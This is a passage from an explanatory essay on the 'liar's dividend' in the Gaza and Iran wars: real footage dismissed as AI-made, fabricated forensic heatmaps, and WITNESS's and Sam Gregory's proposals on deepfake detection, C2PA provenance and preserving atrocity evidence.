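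People on both sides dismissed real images as AI-generated. One user told others not to believe authentic footage of casualties in the Nuseirat refugee camp, calling it "probably AI generated". Others said the same about evidence of the Hamas attack of 7 October, some of them repeating a Hamas representative.

ISD collected only posts that already mentioned AI, so, like the Twitter study of the Zelensky deepfake, it missed people who believed what they saw. Its figure of 62 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often people disbelieved real images overall. It does show that when people on these platforms discussed whether a real image from the war was AI-made, they often wrongly said it was. ISD also found that posts accusing others of using AI were far more common in its sample than deceptive AI content.

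According to Poynter, a paper published on 18 October 2023 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because people have limited attention and a larger supply of fake images doesn't create more demand for them. Felix Simon, a co-author, told Poynter he was more concerned about influential accounts that promote misleading sources.

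This argument fits what fact-checkers saw in the first weeks of the war, but it is mainly about fakes that people believe, and the liar's dividend doesn't depend on how many fakes there are. Still, the point about demand partly applies. People who wanted to deny Palestinian deaths already had the word "Pallywood" for the claim that Palestinians stage their suffering for the camera. If they would have called a video staged anyway, calling it AI-generated is mostly a new way to express the same belief.

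The best experiments on the liar's dividend leave this possibility open. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five such experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

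For written reports, the false claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, which political psychologists usually consider a medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. For video, only one of four tests showed an effect. It used the version of the claim that blamed opponents and took place in November 2022, by which time more participants had heard of deepfakes. The claims did not lower general trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

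In one of the experiments, claiming misinformation worked slightly better than a plain denial, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that today's liars may therefore gain no more than earlier ones did, although they add that plain denials might work better now than they used to.

A newer experiment found a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.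 But an apology admits the offence, so part of the gap is presumably due to the apology hurting the politician's rating. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the effect to the belief that the video was fake.

Neither team tested a situation very like Gaza, where the accuser was usually a stranger with no reputation at stake in the event and the evidence was often a photograph, which neither team used. Viewers also mostly didn't know the people shown. That could make real images easier to dismiss, since Grohmann and colleagues suspect that the lie failed to discredit Schiff's videos partly because many participants found them familiar.

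Gregory's statement that people frequently used claims of AI to dismiss real content holds up well for this war, though he wasn't speaking specifically about it. The stronger idea, that such claims make the public disbelieve atrocities it would otherwise have accepted, remains unproven. There is better evidence that they harm the people accused. Ismail needed strangers' donations for food and had to spend hours proving to them that he existed.

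### By 2026, AI fakes were no longer rare

The finding that AI fakes were few applied to autumn 2023 and is now out of date. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) reports that misinformation early in the Israel–Hamas war relied more on recycled or miscaptioned footage, whereas AI-made content surged in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

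Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?* on 1 April that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had debunked more than 500 false claims since the war with Iran began, and that between a fifth and a quarter of them used AI. That comes to at least 100 AI fakes in about a month, though most of the false claims didn't use AI. AFP gave no matching percentage for October 2023, so the size of the increase since then is uncertain. The percentage can't be used in the detector calculation above, because it is a share of claims already known to be false, and the calculation needs AI's share of all images in circulation.

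False accusations of fakery did not decline as the number of fakes grew. In March 2026, a trick of the light in a real video seemed to give Netanyahu a sixth finger, and a post suggesting that he was dead and the video was AI-generated drew nearly five million views. Netanyahu responded as Zelensky had to the surrender video, by appearing on camera. He filmed himself in a coffee shop with both hands raised, but this did not convince the doubters, who now distrusted any video of him. They shared an AI detector's rating of the coffee-shop clip as "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other detectors classified it as real.

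## His lessons for verification and for documenting atrocities

Netanyahu could film an answer to the people who called him fake, but many of the people whose footage Gregory wants to protect don't have his audience, and some can't safely show their faces. Several of Gregory's remedies therefore start before anyone has questioned a video. *Fortify the Truth* (Gregory, 2023), an article in the *Journal of Human Rights Practice*, proposes precautions for such footage at every stage, including filming, analysis, sharing and preservation. In his House testimony that month, Gregory asked Congress to fund detection research, close the gap in access to detection tools, and support provenance systems that don't collect personal information by default.

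### Filming

A C2PA record can start in the camera:

1. The camera or phone app calculates a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the file. Any change to the picture would produce a different code.
2. The app puts the hash into a record with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
3. If someone crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software signs a new entry that refers back to the first.
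4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. The check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the record without signing the change.

In his late 2023 TED talk, *When AI Can Fake Reality, Who Can You Trust?*, Gregory described a provenance record as a recipe for the mix of AI and human work in what people see and hear. He insisted that it cover "the how of AI-human media making, not the who". In his view, neither a journalist filming under a repressive government nor a satirist using ChatGPT should have to identify themselves to use these tools. In his testimony he accepted that the law might occasionally require people to disclose that something is AI-generated, but he wanted provenance for ordinary footage always to be voluntary. He also wanted people to be able to redact a signed file.

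This condition has a drawback. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) conceded that tying media to identities might help catch malicious actors, but argued that it would also help governments like Iran's track dissidents. Leaving out the name doesn't remove the danger. The time and place of a recording make it useful as evidence of an air strike, but they may also lead the police to the person who filmed it.

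WITNESS helped to shape the standard but still regards the problem as unsolved. Its *Trustworthy by Design* summarises its July 2026 report on surveillance through C2PA. The report works through seven scenarios in which someone misuses provenance systems, for example by exposing identities or profiling behaviour. It concludes that technical standards can't prevent this without rules about who may use the data and how.

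People who don't use the system face a different risk. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which Gregory wrote with Gabi Ivens, drew on 21 interviews with developers, researchers and others who worked on such tools or used them. Ivens and Gregory worried that if viewers came to expect a tick (a checkmark) on every real video, they would distrust footage from anyone who couldn't or wouldn't produce one. That could include people with old phones, weak connections or good reasons to hide their location, as well as anyone who had modified their phone's operating system, because the tools can't guarantee that data from such a phone is genuine. Ivens and Gregory wanted provenance to be one signal of trust among several.

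### Checking

Gregory objects to teaching the public to look for visual glitches because AI developers keep removing them. "Deepfakes didn't blink, they do now," he said in the TED talk. In his testimony he called such flaws temporary failings and cited research on how poorly people detect fakes without them, including a study in which listeners recognised cloned speech only 73 per cent of the time.

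His alternative is to send hard cases to specialists. WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023, and over forty experts donate their time and detection models. A journalist, fact-checker or human rights worker submits a suspicious file, and several teams run their own tools on it. People then review the results, because the tools make mistakes. When one detector wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president, the experts caught the error. WITNESS then explains the findings and their limitations in plain language to whoever submitted the file.

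The TED talk describes how the experts handled three audio clips that people had called deepfakes. For a clip from Sudan, they used a model trained on more than a million examples of synthetic speech and concluded that the recording was almost certainly authentic. For leaked audio of an Indian politician, who said that AI had falsified it, they built a model of his real voice from nearly an hour of samples. They could not reach a conclusion about the third clip, from West Africa, because of background noise and the poor quality of audio from Twitter. Modeling one person's voice requires many verified recordings of that person, which probably do not exist for an unknown witness in Gaza.

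According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, detection tools failed to give reliable results in 36 per cent of the Force's cases in its first two years. Journalists presumably send the Force files they can't resolve themselves, so the tools may do better on ordinary material. The brief doesn't give the total number of cases, though GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the pilot had analysed dozens of clips. Audio made up 64 per cent of cases and still images 5 per cent. The Force therefore had little experience with photographs, which were central to many disputes about Gaza.

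Detectors fail on social media files because many of them look for faint statistical patterns that AI generators leave behind. When WhatsApp or X compresses a video to save space, it discards fine detail and may remove these patterns. The Force got clear results from a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who faced the camera and spoke without background noise. It got no clear results from a low-resolution clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky seeming to make an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine.

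Detectors also fail because of gaps in their training data. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, name Khmer and Libyan Arabic among the languages missing from that data. An expert who doesn't speak the language can't easily notice when the tool is wrong. Many detectors analyse faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions or burning buildings.

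In a case from Georgia, a tool flagged a video as AI partly because someone had blurred sections of it. This is awkward for WITNESS, which has spent years helping people blur faces for their own protection. Following that advice could make a detector more likely to flag a real video as AI.

WITNESS answered these problems with a list of demands. anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, ask whether a detector:

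- works on the compressed and noisy files that people actually share
- explains its result and its limits, and avoids labels such as "real" and "fake"
- is affordable and simple enough for its intended users
- performs equally well across languages, skin tones and regions
- gets regular updates, and disappears from public use when they stop
- fits in with other ways of verifying footage

TRIED is a checklist and doesn't measure how often a detector is wrong. In October 2025, WITNESS (2025) urged NIST, the US standards agency, to include TRIED in standards for detection. *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026), which Gregory co-wrote, followed in March 2026. It describes a test that could provide error rates, using a dataset of more than 50,000 AI-made files, together with real cases from journalists and human rights workers.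 Developers may use the files to evaluate detectors but not to train them, because a detector trained on the files would get a misleadingly good score.

### The Borhan Street video

On 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. It showed a bombed six-storey building, wrecked cars and burst water pipes. The strike was real and killed and injured civilians, but viewers soon asked whether the video was authentic.

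Some of the Force's advanced tools found evidence of generative AI, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies in the scene. Hany Farid and the BBC's verification team, BBC Verify, found no conclusive signs of fakery. This did not establish that the video was authentic, so the two assessments did not flatly contradict each other. The file was also hard to analyze because someone had filmed a monitor playing CCTV footage, losing the original metadata and some of the picture's detail.

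Alimardani and Gregory call the case unresolved, although their own organisation's experts had taken a side. The case weakens Gregory's argument for wider access to specialists, because the specialists had the file and still disagreed. Access is still valuable when the alternative is a free website, but it doesn't guarantee an answer.

Analysts had more evidence to work with in a video from the same war posted by Israel's foreign minister. It seemed to show a precise strike blowing open the gates of Tehran's Evin prison. They found that it contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021, and the Force's examination also suggested that the video was AI-made. The BBC and Sky News had shared it almost at once, before these findings.

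Someone documenting the Borhan Street attack may be wise to leave out the disputed clip. Other evidence had confirmed the strike, and including a video that might be synthetic would give anyone who wanted to deny the deaths something to challenge.

### Fake forensics

People can use the language of AI detection to discredit real evidence, as happened in the 2026 war. On 1 March Erfan Kouchari, a photojournalist for a state-affiliated Iranian agency, took pictures after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user then said the photographs were very likely AI-generated, and posted output from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT along with "heatmaps" of the pictures. A forensic heatmap colours the parts of an image where a tool has detected irregularities.

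These heatmaps were probably fabricated. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026), anlen and Alimardani showed them to two specialists. Nikos Sarris said the heatmaps didn't pick out meaningful flaws and that detectors of AI-made images usually score the picture as a whole. İlke Demir thought the heatmaps were AI-generated, partly because the legend read "Low / High / Map".

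Kouchari posted his original files beside the edited versions but predicted that this would convince nobody, and he later deleted the post. The best evidence came from Hamid Vakili, a second photographer, who photographed the same scene seconds later from another position.

On 9 March an X account made a similar accusation about a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. This time the forensic method was real, but the account had applied it to a screenshot of an Instagram post, so the results were not valid for the original picture. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

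Under TRIED, detectors should show which part of a file was manipulated, which helps fact-checkers who know how to read the output. Most other people can't tell a real heatmap of the manipulated areas from an invented one. Better explanations could therefore make fake ones more persuasive, unless the public can see who did the analysis and repeat it on the original file.

### Publishing

A provenance record helps the public only if it survives publication. A platform may strip the metadata when it re-encodes an upload, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's record. C2PA lets software use a watermark or digital fingerprint to match a stripped file to a stored copy of its record, but somebody has to run that search and show viewers the result.

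In 2026 this rarely happened. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that most phones didn't sign images when they took them, most AI models didn't embed provenance, and most platforms didn't display it. For the war with Iran, she said, "provenance isn't yet a factor". She and anlen suggested starting with photo agencies, which could require credentials from their photographers. That would have covered Kouchari's pictures, which a wire service distributed, but it would not help a resident with a phone.

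Gregory wants responsibility to be shared by everyone from the companies that build AI models to the platforms that host the results. He acknowledged a major weakness in this plan when he told Congress that people can remove the invisible watermark from some open-source image generators by deleting the line of code that produces it. He cited an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. A picture without an AI watermark may therefore still be AI-generated.

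Even a perfect provenance record describes only the file. If a phone had signed the recording of the Borhan Street monitor, the signature would show that someone had filmed a screen, but not whether the footage on it was real. A signed copy of the Rafah aid-site video would have rebutted the claim that it was AI-generated, but not the claim that it was propaganda. Gregory himself warned in his testimony against treating provenance as proof of truth. He gave the example of a state television channel that signs its unreliable reports while a citizen journalist can't safely sign real ones.

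Provenance should work better against shallowfakes, which were the most common deception of October 2023 and which AI detectors aren't built to catch. If an old video from Syria carried a signed date, it would be hard to pass off as new footage from Gaza. However, a deceiver can simply strip the record, and nearly everything else online lacks one too. Viewers would become suspicious only if they expected real footage to carry a record, an expectation that *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* warned against. For now, provenance is more useful for defending a real image than for exposing a false one, so it is a better answer to the problem in Gaza than to something like the Zelensky video.

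### Preserving

Gregory wants people to think about preserving a video while it is still news. An original file gives a detector far more information than a copy from social media, and it can settle arguments about whether the video was edited. In early 2026, after federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed resident Alex Pretti, someone used AI to make an image from the real footage look clearer and more dramatic. People then used the altered image to discredit the authentic evidence. But bystanders' videos had contradicted the official account, and Gregory called the case "clearly an affirmation that we can still show what's real with video", according to WITNESS's *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026).

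Corroboration matters at least as much as the original. The Force's experts used methods other than AI detection in a third of their cases. In one, people online said a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier on prosthetic legs showed him giving a Nazi salute. The detectors gave conflicting results on whether the photograph was AI-made, so the experts traced related accounts, compared similar images, and decided that it was authentic. When a file is too degraded for detectors, anlen and Wojciak recommend satellite images, witness testimony, connected footage, and working out the time of day from details in the scene. Each can support a video even if nobody can prove from the file alone that AI wasn't used.

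Atrocity footage limits human review. A human rights group once sent the Force a video so graphic that some of the experts chose not to watch it and relied on their tools. The tools agreed with one another, but Wojciak and anlen ask what investigators should trust if the tools disagree in such a case.

In *Fortify the Truth*, Gregory also argues that communities should control the systems that preserve their footage. A platform can delete a graphic video under its own rules, and a company that stores location data may have to hand it to a government. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), writing about digital evidence, add that communities can lose influence over their own accounts of events when experts in richer countries develop and run all the authentication tools. One of their examples is WITNESS-supported work with Rohingya people. Local control is risky in a war, since an archive in Gaza may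 not survive the bombing it documents. Keeping copies in several places would help, as long as the community still decides who may see them.

Courts can use safeguards that social media lacks, such as questioning the person who filmed a video and examining the original. They have accepted online footage from Ukraine. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over the shooting down of flight MH17 in 2014, relying partly on intercepted phone calls and on photographs and videos of the missile launcher. That footage predates modern AI video, so the case is a limited guide to how judges will treat recordings from the current wars. Human Rights Watch and the investigative group Bellingcat are preserving digital evidence for possible future proceedings. The Reuters Institute notes that investigators must now show whether an image is synthetic, as well as where and when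 it was taken.

This makes Gregory's rule about "how" and "who" harder to follow. A newspaper reader can judge a video without knowing who filmed it, but a court may want that person to testify. An archive could publish a redacted copy and keep the original, with the witness's name, for investigators it trusts. Ivens and Gregory noted in 2019 that most courts require fairly little evidence that a video is authentic. They feared that deepfakes would lead judges to expect costly forensic proof, which victims with little money and an old phone would struggle to provide.
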